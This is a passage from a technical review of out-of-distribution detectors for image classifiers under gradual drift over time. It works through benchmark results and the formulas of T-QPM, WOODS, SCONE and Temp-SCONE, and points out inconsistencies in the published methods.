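| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to reject known objects before unknown ones. With nearest neighbours, a sketch of a known object scored lower than a photograph of an unknown one in about 74% of pairs. The two distance scores did worst on sketches, but they were also the weakest on ordinary photographs. Between photographs and sketches, the energy score's AUROC fell the most, by 0.40, and the other three fell by about 0.33 each, so the table doesn't show that this change affects distance scores more than others.

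Sketches also look less like the training photographs than most new classes do, and that alone might explain their low scores. To check this, Yang and colleagues used a separate network to measure how far each image was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1k, then compared renditions with new classes at similar distances. Energy and two newer scores, ViM and ReAct, still flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes.

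A mild change to an image can be enough to make a detector less reliable. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class, lowered the classifier's confidence only from about 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, the energy score ranked the picture above more than 99% of the unknown images. Afterwards, the energy score ranked it above 83.7% of them, and ViM above only 61.6%. This is one picture chosen as an illustration, but it fits how the scores are calculated from the logits, since the energy score can fall while MSP stays almost the same.

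One test used networks with random weights, which had learned no classes. The detectors performed at chance with these networks on ImageNet-OOD, as a sound detector should. But they still flagged blurred images as OOD and accepted noisy ones as ID, so some of their response to appearance does not come from what the classifier learned. This matters for photographs taken over many years, because sharpness and grain change with the cameras people use.

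*Full-spectrum detection* is a standard test for this problem. It adds altered images of known classes to the ID test set, which the detector should accept, and leaves the OOD images unchanged. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on ImageNet-1k. It added 10,000 corrupted photographs covering 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity, a set of renditions, and ImageNet-V2, a set of ordinary photographs of the same classes collected later. Against unknown classes that are hard to tell from the known ones, the AUROC of MSP fell from 0.760 to 0.608. Most methods lost more than 0.10, and even MOS, which had the smallest drop, fell from 0.729 to 0.662. Since the OOD images did not change, the whole loss comes from the scores of ID images, as in the middle column of the invented example.

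CLIP-based detectors lose separation too. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) splits ImageNet-1k into 500 known and 500 unknown classes, dividing close relatives between the two halves, so that the dalmatian is known and the Great Pyrenees unknown. When images with the same kinds of alteration were added to both halves, AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.07 for all nine methods. For Maximum Concept Matching, it fell from 0.743 to 0.688. A change common to all pictures, such as new image processing, may therefore reduce separation as well as make the threshold stale.

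Noda and colleagues also ran a test with dated images. They divided the 62 land-use classes of a satellite collection into known and unknown halves, and the later test images came from different years than the training images. AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.56, close to guessing, probably because the task was too hard for these models. The results don't support drift as the cause, because the benchmark gives one AUROC for all years together, and the classifiers were slightly more accurate on images from the new years than on those from the training years.

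*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that changes in style affect detectors less than changes in content. Long and colleagues sorted ImageNet-21k images into eight levels of difference from ImageNet-1k in content and eight in style, and ran detectors on each combination. For MSP, AUROC changed by 5.6 percentage points per level of content and 2.0 per level of style, and most other methods showed a similar pattern. But the content and style levels have no common unit, which makes the two figures hard to compare. The experiment also varied the style of only the OOD images, not the ID test images, so it can't show how often a detector rejects a known object with a new look. In a second experiment with generated pictures, extreme styles such as papercut made many detectors more likely to flag an image, which agrees with Yang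 and colleagues.

All of this evidence comes from images that somebody altered or chose for their style, and a sketch differs from a photograph far more than a 2014 camera differs from a 2007 one. The experiments show that a changed look lowers the scores of known objects, but they don't measure how much a decade of design changes would lower them. Naiknaware and Sekeh report that, on dated photographs, both their detector and DPM, the method they compare it with, got worse in later periods.

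### Ten years of network traffic

The clearest long record of a detector's decline comes from computer security. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) used traffic that Kyoto University recorded from 2006 to 2015 on decoy computers set up to attract attackers. It tested eleven methods for distinguishing normal connections from attacks, all trained on the years up to 2010. The AUROC of one classical method, Local Outlier Factor, was 0.915 on new data from the training years, 0.793 on 2011–2013 and 0.350 on 2014–2015. Nine of the eleven methods got worse between the training years and 2011–2013. One exception, a small language model, rose from 0.845 to 0.861 and then fell to 0.282 on 2014–2015. The other was close to guessing in all three periods.

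A detector with an AUROC of 0.35 tends to rank attacks as more normal than normal traffic, so changing the threshold cannot fix it. Dragoi and colleagues found that attacks in the last two years resembled normal connections from the training years. The final fall was also partly due to an abrupt change in traffic. Between 2013 and 2014, the share of DNS traffic, which translates website names into addresses, rose from 4% to 37%, so only the decline up to 2013 is a fair example of slow drift.

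Regular retraining helped somewhat in a newer study, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), which tracked detectors of fraudulent transactions over four successive time windows. The F1 score, which combines missed frauds and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 for a detector that was never updated. Retrained detectors stayed 6% to 10% ahead but also declined. Fraud became rarer over the same windows, which by itself tends to lower F1.

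### Should a detector flag a known object that has changed?

So far, every rejected mirrorless camera has counted as an error. Some researchers would count the rejection as a success if the classifier mislabels the image, because they treat OOD detection as *failure detection*, in which the detector should accept only images that the classifier labels correctly. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the usual reason for flagging altered images, which is that a network can become unreliable on them. The view persists in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which evaluates its detector partly by how well it flags corrupted photographs and renditions of known classes.

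In Zhang and colleagues' full-spectrum test, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 54% when the altered images were included. A detector that accepted every known object would therefore have passed on a wrong label for almost half of them.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless want detectors to accept altered images, for two reasons. First, a person sorting pictures would not call a blurry dog something new. Second, a system usually withholds the classifier's answer when the detector flags an image, so flagging altered images wastes any ability the classifier has to handle them. *COOkeD* (2025) also counts altered images as ID because the classifier should be able to handle them. Li and colleagues add that designers build networks to give the same answer when only the appearance changes, so using the network's output to detect such changes works against the design. They also found that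 when they trained a small network to give low-confidence answers on a collection of outside images, a common way to improve detection, its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by more than ten points.

What a detector should flag depends on how its flags are used. If a museum uses it to find kinds of object missing from its catalogue, flagging a camera because its look has changed is unhelpful, whether or not the classifier would have labelled it correctly. If a driving system acts on each answer without human review, a car in fog that the classifier mistakes for open road is as dangerous as an unknown animal, and the system should slow down for both.

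If a person can review flagged images, the size of the drift affects whether review is worth its cost. On CLEAR, a classifier trained on the first labelled bucket correctly labelled 82% of the pictures from the last. Sending all those pictures to a reviewer would be worth it only if a wrong label cost more than about 5.6 times as much as a review (1 divided by 0.18). At the 54% accuracy of the full-spectrum pool, a wrong label would have to cost only about 2.2 times as much. With drift like that measured on everyday objects, accepting the drifted pictures without review is therefore better unless mistakes are expensive.

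A single score does not serve both new-class detection and failure detection well. Yang and colleagues evaluated the same detectors on both tasks. On sketches, the AUROC of MSP rose from 0.464 to 0.768 when the detector had to accept only correctly classified images, so MSP is much better at indicating whether the classifier is right than whether the object is known. In their comparison on ordinary photographs, Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit as the score, was slightly better than MSP at detecting new classes (0.805 against 0.798) but worse at detecting failures (0.841 against 0.869). The two scores ranked the unknown images almost identically. Max-Logit gained its small lead by giving higher scores to known objects that the classifier had mislabelled, which is correct for new-class detection but wrong for failure detection.

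One remedy is to identify the type of shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes this because different shifts carry different risks and need different responses. For example, a noisy image needs cleaning, while a new class needs a new label. The detector could then report a mirrorless camera as a known object with an uncertain label, and the operator could decide whether to check it.

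## How does a detector with separate reference statistics for each period work?

A detector's outdated reference can be rebuilt from recent labelled images of the known classes. T-QPM, the CLIP-based detector of Naiknaware and Sekeh, rebuilds part of its reference this way in every period. It recomputes a visual prototype for each class, keeps the same text vector for each class throughout, and compares every test image with both. New designs of known classes then count as typical again, but some unknown objects may also start to look typical, and several details of the published method reduce the benefit.

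### DPM, the static forerunner

Maximum Concept Matching scores an image only by how well it matches the class phrases. Zhang, Xu and Xiang (2024) argue in *Vision-Language Dual-Pattern Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that images of the known classes also contain useful information. Their detector, DPM, stores a text vector for each class and a summary of those images, and scores a test image by its similarity to both.

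Suppose the known classes are camera, computer and bus. CLIP might give photographs of cameras an average probability of 0.80 for "camera", 0.15 for "computer" and 0.05 for "bus", because cameras have more in common with computers than with buses. A picture of a torch might also get 0.80 for "camera", but 0.05 for "computer" and 0.15 for "bus". Maximum Concept Matching uses only the largest probability, so it gives the torch the same score as a typical camera. Comparing all three probabilities shows that the two differ.

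DPM summarizes the ID images only once. If cameras later come to look more like computers, a new camera will also have an unusual set of probabilities.

### How T-QPM scores an image

T-QPM (Temporal Quadruple-Pattern Matching) rebuilds the visual summary in each period and also uses a caption that comes with each test image. It compares both the image and the caption with the text vectors and with the visual prototypes, which gives four comparisons.

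The text vectors form a *text bank*. For each of the K classes, CLIP encodes several phrases, such as "a photo of a camera" and "a picture of a camera". T-QPM scales these vectors to length one, adds them and scales the sum to length one. The result, t_k, stays the same in every period.

For a test image x, CLIP's image encoder produces one vector v(x) for the whole picture and one for each small patch of it. T-QPM forms an average a_k(x) of the patch vectors that gives more weight to patches resembling class k, so a camera in the corner of a picture still counts. It then computes

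z_k(x) = (v(x) + γ·a_k(x)) · t_k

p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x)/τ)

The constant γ = 0.2 sets the influence of the patches, and the temperature τ is 1. The K probabilities p(x) form the image's *profile*. The prototype μ_{k,t} is the average profile of the labelled training images of class k from period t, so it is also a list of K probabilities.

Two scores come from the image:

S_text(x) = max_k z_k(x)/τ

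S_vis(x, t) = −min_k Σ_j p_j(x) · ln( p_j(x) / μ_{k,t}[j] )

S_text measures how strongly the image matches its closest class phrase. S_vis, the *visual typicality score*, compares the image's profile with the prototypes. The sum in its formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two profiles are identical and grows as they become more different. T-QPM negates the divergence from the nearest prototype, so a typical image scores close to zero and an unusual one scores lower.

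The caption c goes through the same text encoder as the class phrases, which gives a vector q(c) of length one. Its profile r(c) is the softmax of the similarities q(c)·t_k, again with τ = 1. Two more scores follow:

C_text(c) = max_k q(c) · t_k

C_vis(c, t) = −min_k Σ_j r_j(c) · ln( r_j(c) / μ_{k,t}[j] )

The final score adds the image scores and subtracts the caption scores:

S(x, c, t) = S_text(x) + β·S_vis(x, t) − γ_cap·C_text(c) − η·C_vis(c, t)

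Here γ_cap is a positive constant, while β and η are positive weights that start at about 1.31 and 0.97 and change during training. CLIP stays frozen. In period 0, T-QPM sets the threshold δ at the 1% quantile of the scores of the labelled ID images, so 99% of them pass. In each later period, it rebuilds the prototypes and retrains β and η but keeps δ.

### What a new prototype changes

Suppose the camera prototype was (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) in the first period, in the order camera, computer, bus. Ten periods later it is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), because cameras now have large screens. A photograph of a new camera has the profile (0.58, 0.32, 0.10), and the prototypes of the other two classes are further away. Its divergence from the old camera prototype is

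0.58·ln(0.58/0.80) + 0.32·ln(0.32/0.15) + 0.10·ln(0.10/0.05) ≈ −0.187 + 0.243 + 0.069 ≈ 0.125

With the new prototype, the same sum is

0.58·ln(0.58/0.60) + 0.32·ln(0.32/0.30) + 0.10·ln(0.10/0.10) ≈ −0.020 + 0.021 + 0 ≈ 0.001

S_vis therefore rises by 0.124. At the starting weight of 1.31, this adds 0.16 to the final score.

An unknown gadget with the profile (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) gains even more. Its divergence from the camera prototype falls from 0.422 to 0.121. The new prototype has three quarters of the old probability for "camera" and twice the old probability for each of the other classes, so any image's divergence from it falls by

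0.693 − 0.981 · p_camera(x)

As long as the camera prototype is the nearest, the update raises scores most for images that look less like cameras. It brings the new camera's score back up, but it also narrows the divergence gap between the new camera and the gadget from 0.296 to 0.120.

This happens because cameras have become harder to tell from the other known classes, which makes their prototype flatter. If the prototype had changed in the opposite direction, from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), the update would have helped in two ways, by lowering a typical new camera's divergence from 0.092 to zero and raising the gadget's from 0.121 to 0.422.

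The fixed text bank also limits how much an update can correct. If a typical camera's "camera" logit falls by 0.98 and the other two stay the same, its profile changes from (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), and S_text also falls by 0.98. A new prototype can't reverse this drop, because S_text uses only the text bank. Naiknaware and Sekeh describe the bank as a stable anchor, and it does keep the meaning of "camera" from drifting, but new cameras that fit the old phrases less well still score lower.

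### One threshold for a changing score

Naiknaware and Sekeh keep δ fixed so that results from different periods are comparable. But the prototypes and weights change from period to period, so the same δ applies to a differently computed score each time. In the example, an unchanged photograph's score rises by 0.16 when the prototype changes. The gadget's score rises by 0.39 and may now exceed a threshold it used to fall below.

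The problem starts in period 0, because the pseudocode sets δ before it trains β and η. If training raised β from 1.31 to 2, the score of an ID image with an S_vis of −0.5 would drop by 0.34 and could fall below δ. The 99% coverage is therefore guaranteed only for the untrained score.

T-QPM has labelled ID images from all periods, so it could recompute the 1% quantile for each period. This would keep coverage on those images at 99%, but the share of OOD images it misses could still change.

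### What training can and can't adjust

Training minimises a sum of three losses:

L = L_ID + 0.5·L_cov + 1.0·L_temp

L_ID is the ordinary classification loss on ID images and on copies of them with blur or JPEG compression. It depends only on the logits z_k, which come from the frozen CLIP encoders, the fixed text bank and the constant γ. It doesn't include β or η, so its gradient with respect to both is zero. If β and η are the only trained parameters, L_ID has no effect on training, and training can't change which class the classifier picks.

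L_cov is the average difference between the final scores of a clean image and its altered copy. If both images have the same caption, the caption scores cancel, so η doesn't affect this loss either. The loss does affect β, but not necessarily for the better. When blur lowers both S_text and S_vis, the easiest way to shrink the difference is to reduce β, which gives less weight to the prototypes.

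The third loss, L_temp, discourages changes in coverage. It uses the quantity

A_t = average over the ID images of σ( (δ − S(x, c, t)) / 0.1 ), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a))

and penalises |A_t − A_{t−1}|, separately for clean and altered images. Naiknaware and Sekeh call A_t "above-threshold coverage", but it measures the share *below* the threshold. An image that passes by 0.2 contributes 0.12 to the average, while one that fails by 0.2 contributes 0.88. The slip doesn't affect training, because the share above the threshold is one minus the share below it, and both change by the same amount. A reader who took A_t for coverage would get it backwards, however. The formula fits "average thresholded confidence", which is what the abbreviation ATC stands for in their abstract and in Temp-SCONE, an earlier detector that penalises changes in the same way.

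The penalty also compares each period only with the one before. If coverage starts at 99% and falls by one point in each of nine steps, each step adds only a small penalty, but coverage ends at 90%. Comparing each period with period 0 would prevent this. The pseudocode also estimates A_t from batches of 64 images. At 99% coverage, such a batch contains fewer than one rejected image on average, so the estimate will vary a lot between batches.

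None of the three losses trains the detector to score known images above unknown ones. The ablation table lists a fourth loss, L_OOD, which presumably would, but it is missing from the formula for the total loss, and Naiknaware and Sekeh write that they use OOD images only for testing.

### Two descriptions of the same parts

The paper describes the prototypes in two ways. The main text and pseudocode define μ_{k,t} as an average profile of K probabilities, but the implementation details define it as an average of the image vectors, scaled to length one. CLIP's vectors here have 512 entries, some negative, and don't sum to one. The KL formula doesn't work on such a vector, so the code must either convert it into probabilities or compare it in some other way.

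Averaging the profiles and averaging the image vectors can produce different prototypes. Suppose half of all cameras have the profile (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the other half have (0.30, 0.65, 0.05). Their average profile is (0.60, 0.35, 0.05). Averaging the logits and then converting them to probabilities gives about (0.69, 0.24, 0.07). Averaging image vectors has roughly the same effect as averaging logits, since the logits are close to linear in the vectors. A new camera could therefore be near one version of the prototype and further from the other.

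The method and experimental sections also differ on what training changes. According to the method section, only the two weights change. The experimental section mentions a "projection module" that adapts to each period, which suggests a layer that transforms CLIP's vectors. The phrase may be left over from DPM, which has a trained version with projection layers. A trained projection would give L_ID a purpose, because L_ID would then shape the vectors and the predicted classes. But the method would have far more than two trained parameters, and the threshold from period 0 would be even less meaningful in later periods.

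### Why matching captions lower the score

Naiknaware and Sekeh subtract points when a caption matches a known class because an unknown object's caption may mention a known one. For example, a photo of an okapi might have the caption "testing my new camera". The caption suggests a known class but the picture doesn't, and this mismatch is a reason to suspect that the object is unknown.

The formula, however, subtracts the match with the caption whatever the picture shows. A real camera with the same caption loses as many points as the okapi, so the caption scores don't help separate them. More ordinary captions can make them harder to separate. If a camera's caption matches the text bank at 0.9 and "an okapi eating leaves" matches at 0.6, then with γ_cap = 0.1 the camera loses 0.09 and the okapi only 0.06. The reasoning applies to a conflict between caption and picture, which a score that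 compared r(c) directly with p(x) would measure.

Naiknaware and Sekeh nevertheless report that both caption scores raise AUROC in their tests. The simplest explanation is that the captions of the unknown images match the known classes better than the captions of the known images do. If so, the scores might not raise AUROC on data with other captions.

Calculating δ requires a caption for each image, but T-QPM's labelled training set contains only images and labels. When captions are missing, Sekeh and Wisell (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Environment-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models*, pair each ID image with a text from the class text bank. If T-QPM did the same, an image of a camera paired with the text vector for "camera" would have a C_text of 1, the highest possible value, and would lose more points than any unknown image with a lower C_text.

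The caption scores also counteract the effect of the new prototypes, because C_vis uses those prototypes too. If the new camera's caption has the same profile as its picture, the change of prototype adds 0.16 to the final score through S_vis and subtracts 0.12 through C_vis, a net increase of only 0.04.

A real caption would probably have a flatter profile, because the similarities q(c)·t_k lie between −1 and 1 and a softmax with a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities close together. Similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 become (0.39, 0.32, 0.29). If the camera prototype is also the nearest to this profile, C_vis rises by 0.31 with the new prototype, and the final score falls by 0.14 even though the picture now fits almost perfectly. With 100 classes, even a caption vector identical to one class vector and opposite to the other 99 would give that class a probability of only 7%. The formulas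 don't include CLIP's usual factor of about 100, but the code may multiply the similarities by it before the softmax, which would make the profiles much sharper.

### The cost of labels in every period

Labelling every known class in every period takes a lot of work. The 10-class version of CLEAR required 3,000 checked photographs per bucket. Estimating the average profile takes fewer. If the "camera" probability varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 between photographs, 25 of them are enough to estimate its average to within about 0.04. Estimating a 1% quantile takes more, since only one image in a hundred falls below it.

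These images also have to come from a source other than the detector's accepted images. If annotators label only accepted images, they never see the mirrorless cameras that the detector wrongly rejected, and the new prototype will leave those cameras out.

T-QPM scores the test images of each period against prototypes from that same period. This is harder in use, because images of new cameras would reach the detector before annotators had labelled enough of them. The detector would have to use the previous period's prototypes at first, which matters little as long as the drift is gradual. It must also know which period an image belongs to, or it will compare an old photograph uploaded late with the wrong prototypes.

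### Windows, weighted averages and pooled references

T-QPM discards the old prototype completely at each update, whereas simpler schemes keep some information from earlier periods. Below, m_t is the average profile of one class's labelled images in period t, and we assume that every period supplies the same number of images.

A *sliding window* averages the last W periods:

μ_t = (m_t + m_{t−1} + … + m_{t−W+1}) / W

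T-QPM is the case W = 1. An *exponentially weighted average* mixes the newest images with the previous reference, where α lies between 0 and 1:

μ_t = α·m_t + (1 − α)·μ_{t−1}

A *pooled reference* uses all periods so far. It can be a single average, (m_0 + … + m_t)/(t + 1), or it can consist of every old prototype, in which case only the nearest one counts.

Suppose the camera prototype moves from (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) in ten equal steps. The new camera has the profile (0.58, 0.32, 0.10), the old camera (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and the gadget (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). The table gives the divergence of each profile from each reference after the last step. With a good reference, the divergence is low for both cameras and high for the gadget.

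| Reference for "camera" | New camera | Old camera | Unknown gadget |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period, never updated | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.422 |
| Latest period only | 0.001 | 0.092 | 0.121 |
| Window of three periods | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Average over all periods | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.232 |
| All prototypes kept, nearest counts | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.121 |

Statistics from the latest period alone fit the new camera best but make the old one look nearly as unusual as the gadget, which is a problem while old cameras remain in use. The reference that was never updated leaves the widest gap between the gadget and the cameras because the drift in this example makes the prototype flatter. If the drift went in the other direction, that reference would do much worse.

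A window of W periods lags behind steady drift by (W − 1)/2 periods, but it averages over more images, which reduces sampling noise. In the example, the "camera" probability falls by 0.02 per period. With the standard deviation of 0.2 assumed above and only 25 labelled photographs per period, a window of two or three periods gives the smallest squared error, about 0.0009 against 0.0016 for one period. With 300 photographs, one period is best. T-QPM's use of one period is therefore sensible when labels are plentiful, while a class with few new photographs needs a longer window. A longer window can also even out the seasonal differences between CLEAR's buckets. Naiknaware and Sekeh compare T-QPM with detectors such as Maximum Concept Matching and DPM, but not with a windowed version of T-QPM, so the best window length for real photographs remains unknown.

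In the long run, an exponentially weighted average with α = 2/(W + 1) has the same lag and sampling noise as a window of W periods. With α = 1/2, it gives practically the same values as the three-period window in the table. It is easier to store because it needs only one vector per class instead of the last W averages. But three updates after a sudden change, the three-period window no longer includes the old look, while the weighted average still gives the old look a weight of one eighth.

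The average over all periods has the least noise and works best for fashions that return, as they seem to have done in the Yearbook portraits, but its lag grows without limit if the drift continues. It also may not match any actual camera. If half of all cameras have the profile (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and the other half have (0.30, 0.65, 0.05), their average has a divergence of 0.27 from the first kind and 0.19 from the second.

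Keeping every prototype avoids this, since each camera can match a prototype of its own kind, but each added prototype also gives unknown objects another chance to match. Sekeh and Wisell prove the corresponding result for a detector that scores an image by its best match in a growing pool of text vectors. Adding vectors can never lower an image's score, so at a fixed threshold the share of missed OOD images can never fall. In their setting, successive environments contain different classes and images from earlier environments count as OOD, so the pool comes to include text vectors for classes the detector should reject. Temporal drift doesn't create this worst case, because old cameras still belong to a known class. But the inequality follows from taking the best match, so it also holds for visual prototypes.

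Instead of pooling, Sekeh and Wisell propose weighting the match with an earlier environment by how similar that environment is to the current one, and subtracting the match when the two environments are too different. With labelled images from the current period, an operator could also raise the threshold after each addition until coverage returns to its target. Keeping an old prototype is then worthwhile only if it raises the scores of known objects near the threshold more than those of unknown objects.

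## Can a detector be trained to keep its confidence stable over time?

Training can keep a classifier's average confidence steady from one period to the next, but steady confidence does not guarantee correct labels or good detection. *Temp-SCONE* (Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tried this kind of training on dated photographs. It builds on two older methods, WOODS and SCONE, and adds a penalty on changes in confidence. It retrains the whole network in every period, whereas T-QPM leaves CLIP frozen and updates its reference. In tests, Temp-SCONE mostly raised accuracy on noisy pictures, but its effect on the detection of unknown objects was less consistent.

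### WOODS: learning from an unlabelled mixture

A deployed classifier steadily receives unlabelled images, some of known objects and some of unknown ones. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh et al., 2022) introduces WOODS, a method that trains a detector on this unsorted mixture along with labelled ID images.

WOODS accepts an image x when its energy score S(x) is at least 0. (The papers use E = −S, so their inequalities are reversed.) Training minimizes the share of images in the mixture that the detector accepts, under two constraints. The detector may reject at most a share α of the labelled ID images, and the classifier's error on those images may not exceed τ.

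Suppose the mixture contains 900 known and 100 unknown objects, and α is 5%. If the known objects in the mixture look like the labelled ones, the first constraint keeps about 855 of them accepted. Once training has rejected the other 45 or so, it can reduce the number of accepted objects further only by rejecting unknown ones.

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Katz-Samuels and colleagues report that WOODS has an average FPR95 48.1 points lower than that of a strong detector trained on ID images alone. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on photographs of plants, calls the WOODS assumption the most realistic of those it compares, because ordinary use produces mixtures of known and unknown objects. But the usual test is easier than ordinary use, where an operator can't count on next year's unknown objects resembling this year's. *How Does Unlabeled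 Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) describes a test in which a detector that has to reject pictures of house numbers first trains on a mixture in which 10% of the pictures are house numbers from the same collection.

### SCONE: a margin for altered images

WOODS can learn to reject known objects whose appearance has changed. If 200 of the 900 known objects are mirrorless cameras and all the labelled cameras are older types, neither constraint stops the detector from rejecting the 200, and each rejection improves the training objective.

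*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. In its mixture, 30% of the pictures were altered digits and 40% were clothes, which served as the unknown objects. After WOODS training, the classifier correctly classified 97.9% of clean digits but only 88.1% of altered ones.

The SCONE method requires labelled in-distribution (ID) images to score above a *margin* m > 0 instead of just above zero. The detector still accepts any image that scores zero or higher, so an altered ID image can score somewhat lower than the original and still be accepted. WOODS is the special case where m = 0.

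The margin can also help keep the predicted class correct. With two classes, let f be the difference between their logits, so that its sign decides the class. Suppose an altered image's features lie within a distance r of those of a labelled image of the same class, and f changes by at most L per unit of distance. The altered image then keeps the correct label if the labelled one has |f| > L·r. Bai and colleagues set the two logits to f/2 and −f/2, which gives S = log(e^(f/2) + e^(−f/2)), so a large enough margin forces |f| above any given value. For L·r = 2, the margin has to be about 1.13. A greater change in the camera increases r and therefore requires a larger margin.

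This argument covers only classification. With those two logits, S never falls below log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the detector in the proof would accept every image, known or unknown. The evidence for detection comes from experiments. On the digits, SCONE raised accuracy on altered pictures to 96.5% and lowered FPR95 from 0.19% to 0.02%. On altered CIFAR-10 photographs, it raised accuracy from 52.8% to 84.7%.

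### The penalty on changes in confidence

Temp-SCONE keeps the margin and adds a measure of confidence, for which it offers two choices. *Average confidence* (AC) is the mean of the classifier's highest class probability over a set of images. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) is the share of images whose confidence falls below a cut-off c:

ATC = average over the images of 1{ s(x) < c }

Here s(x) is the confidence, and the indicator 1{…} equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced ATC in 2022 to estimate error without new labels. If a classifier gets 10% of its labelled images wrong, c is the confidence below which 10% of the labelled images fall. If 18% of later images fall below the same c, the estimated error is 18%. A higher ATC therefore means lower confidence.

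Naiknaware and colleagues define temporal shift as

| ATC_{t+1} − ATC_t | ≤ ε

for a small constant ε. This inequality describes stability, since a sequence in which nothing changes satisfies it perfectly. Shift would need ">" in place of "≤". Even then, the definition would be about the classifier's response and not the images, so cameras could change completely without counting as shifted if confidence stayed the same.

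The same inequality serves as a constraint in the formal objective, where it limits rises and falls alike. The pseudocode does something different. In each period t it measures confidence on the labelled ID images (a_t) and on altered copies of them (b_t), then computes

d_ID = max(0, a_{t−1} − a_t)

d_alt = max(0, b_t − b_{t−1})

L_temp = w · (d_ID + d_alt)

The weight w grows with the size of the changes. L_temp is zero in the first period because there is no earlier period to compare with. According to a comment in the pseudocode, the aim is to penalise falling confidence on clean images and rising confidence on altered ones.

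The formulas do this with AC but do the reverse with ATC as defined above, because ATC falls when confidence rises. The table shows invented changes with w = 1.

| Change from one period to the next | AC | Penalty with AC | ATC | Penalty with ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident on clean images | 0.90 → 0.84 | 0.06 | 10% → 18% | 0 |
| More confident on clean images | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0 | 10% → 4% | 0.06 |
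| Less confident on altered images | 0.70 → 0.62 | 0 | 35% → 45% | 0.10 |
| More confident on altered images | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.06 | 35% → 27% | 0 |
| Less confident on cameras, equally more on buses | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0 | 10% → 10% | 0 |

The code may compute the share *above* the cut-off, which would make the two versions agree. The pseudocode also sets the cut-off c equal to a constant that elsewhere stands for the largest tolerated drift. If that constant is below 0.1, no picture in a ten-class problem can have a top probability under the cut-off, because the highest of ten class probabilities is always at least 0.1.

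Penalising higher confidence on altered images is an odd choice even when the formulas work as intended. The new penalty guards against overconfidence on poor pictures, but it counteracts SCONE's margin, which is meant to raise the logits of altered images. As the last row shows, the penalty also misses a drop in confidence on one class if a rise on another class offsets it. Like T-QPM's coverage penalty, it does little to stop a slow decline.

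Temp-SCONE needs more information than WOODS. It trains on labelled ID images from every period, and computing b_t requires knowing which images are altered. Naiknaware and colleagues knew this in their experiments because they made the altered images themselves by adding noise or blur. Nobody could pick out the mirrorless cameras from an unlabelled mixture in the same way.

### What the experiments found

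*Temp-SCONE* appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025. Its main tests split CLEAR into ten periods, with scene photographs from Places365 as unknown images, and Yearbook into seven, with face photographs from FairFace as unknown images. Naiknaware and colleagues trained a convolutional network (WideResNet-40-2) and a vision transformer (DeiT-Small), and compared both versions of the penalty with SCONE. They published these results only as curves, which they describe as follows.

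| Known and unknown images | Network | Accuracy on noisy pictures, against SCONE | FPR95, against SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, FairFace | Convolutional | Higher | Lower |
| Yearbook, FairFace | Transformer | Higher | Lower in early and middle periods |
| CLEAR, Places365 | Convolutional | Higher | Mixed, about equal in late periods |
| CLEAR, Places365 | Transformer | Higher | Lowest with ATC in later periods |

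Accuracy on noisy pictures improved in all four cases. For the convolutional network on CLEAR, this was the only clear gain, and accuracy on clean pictures was slightly lower than SCONE's at first. The comparison on Yearbook also favors the new method, because Naiknaware and colleagues claim only that at least one of the two versions beats SCONE on noisy pictures.

The unknown images raise doubts about both tests. Places365 has categories for hockey arenas, baseball fields and bus interiors, while hockey, baseball and bus are known classes in CLEAR. Unless someone removed those pictures, the test counts the detector as wrong for accepting some images that show known classes. Yearbook normally has two classes, male and female, so a FairFace portrait would belong to a known class. But Naiknaware and colleagues mention 11 classes per period without naming them. These may be individual years,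 since seven periods of 11 classes would cover 77 years, but this is a guess. If so, the classes change from period to period, and the test doesn't show how a detector handles known classes whose look changes.

FPR95 is also a poor measure of the penalty's intended benefit. Stable confidence ought to help most when an operator keeps the same threshold for years, but FPR95 uses a new threshold in every period.

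In their ablation of T-QPM, Naiknaware and Sekeh test a related penalty, the coverage penalty. On the 100-class CLEAR, with everyday photographs from the COCO collection as unknown images, they report an FPR95 of 10.3% with the penalty and 24.9% without it. With the penalty at five times its chosen weight, FPR95 was 19.6%. But the 10.3% comes from a version with L_OOD, the loss missing from T-QPM's stated objective. Without L_OOD, FPR95 was 16.8%, close to the 17.4% that they report for T-QPM where they compare it with DPM. Nobody has tested what the penalty contributes without L_OOD.

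### The control with unrelated datasets

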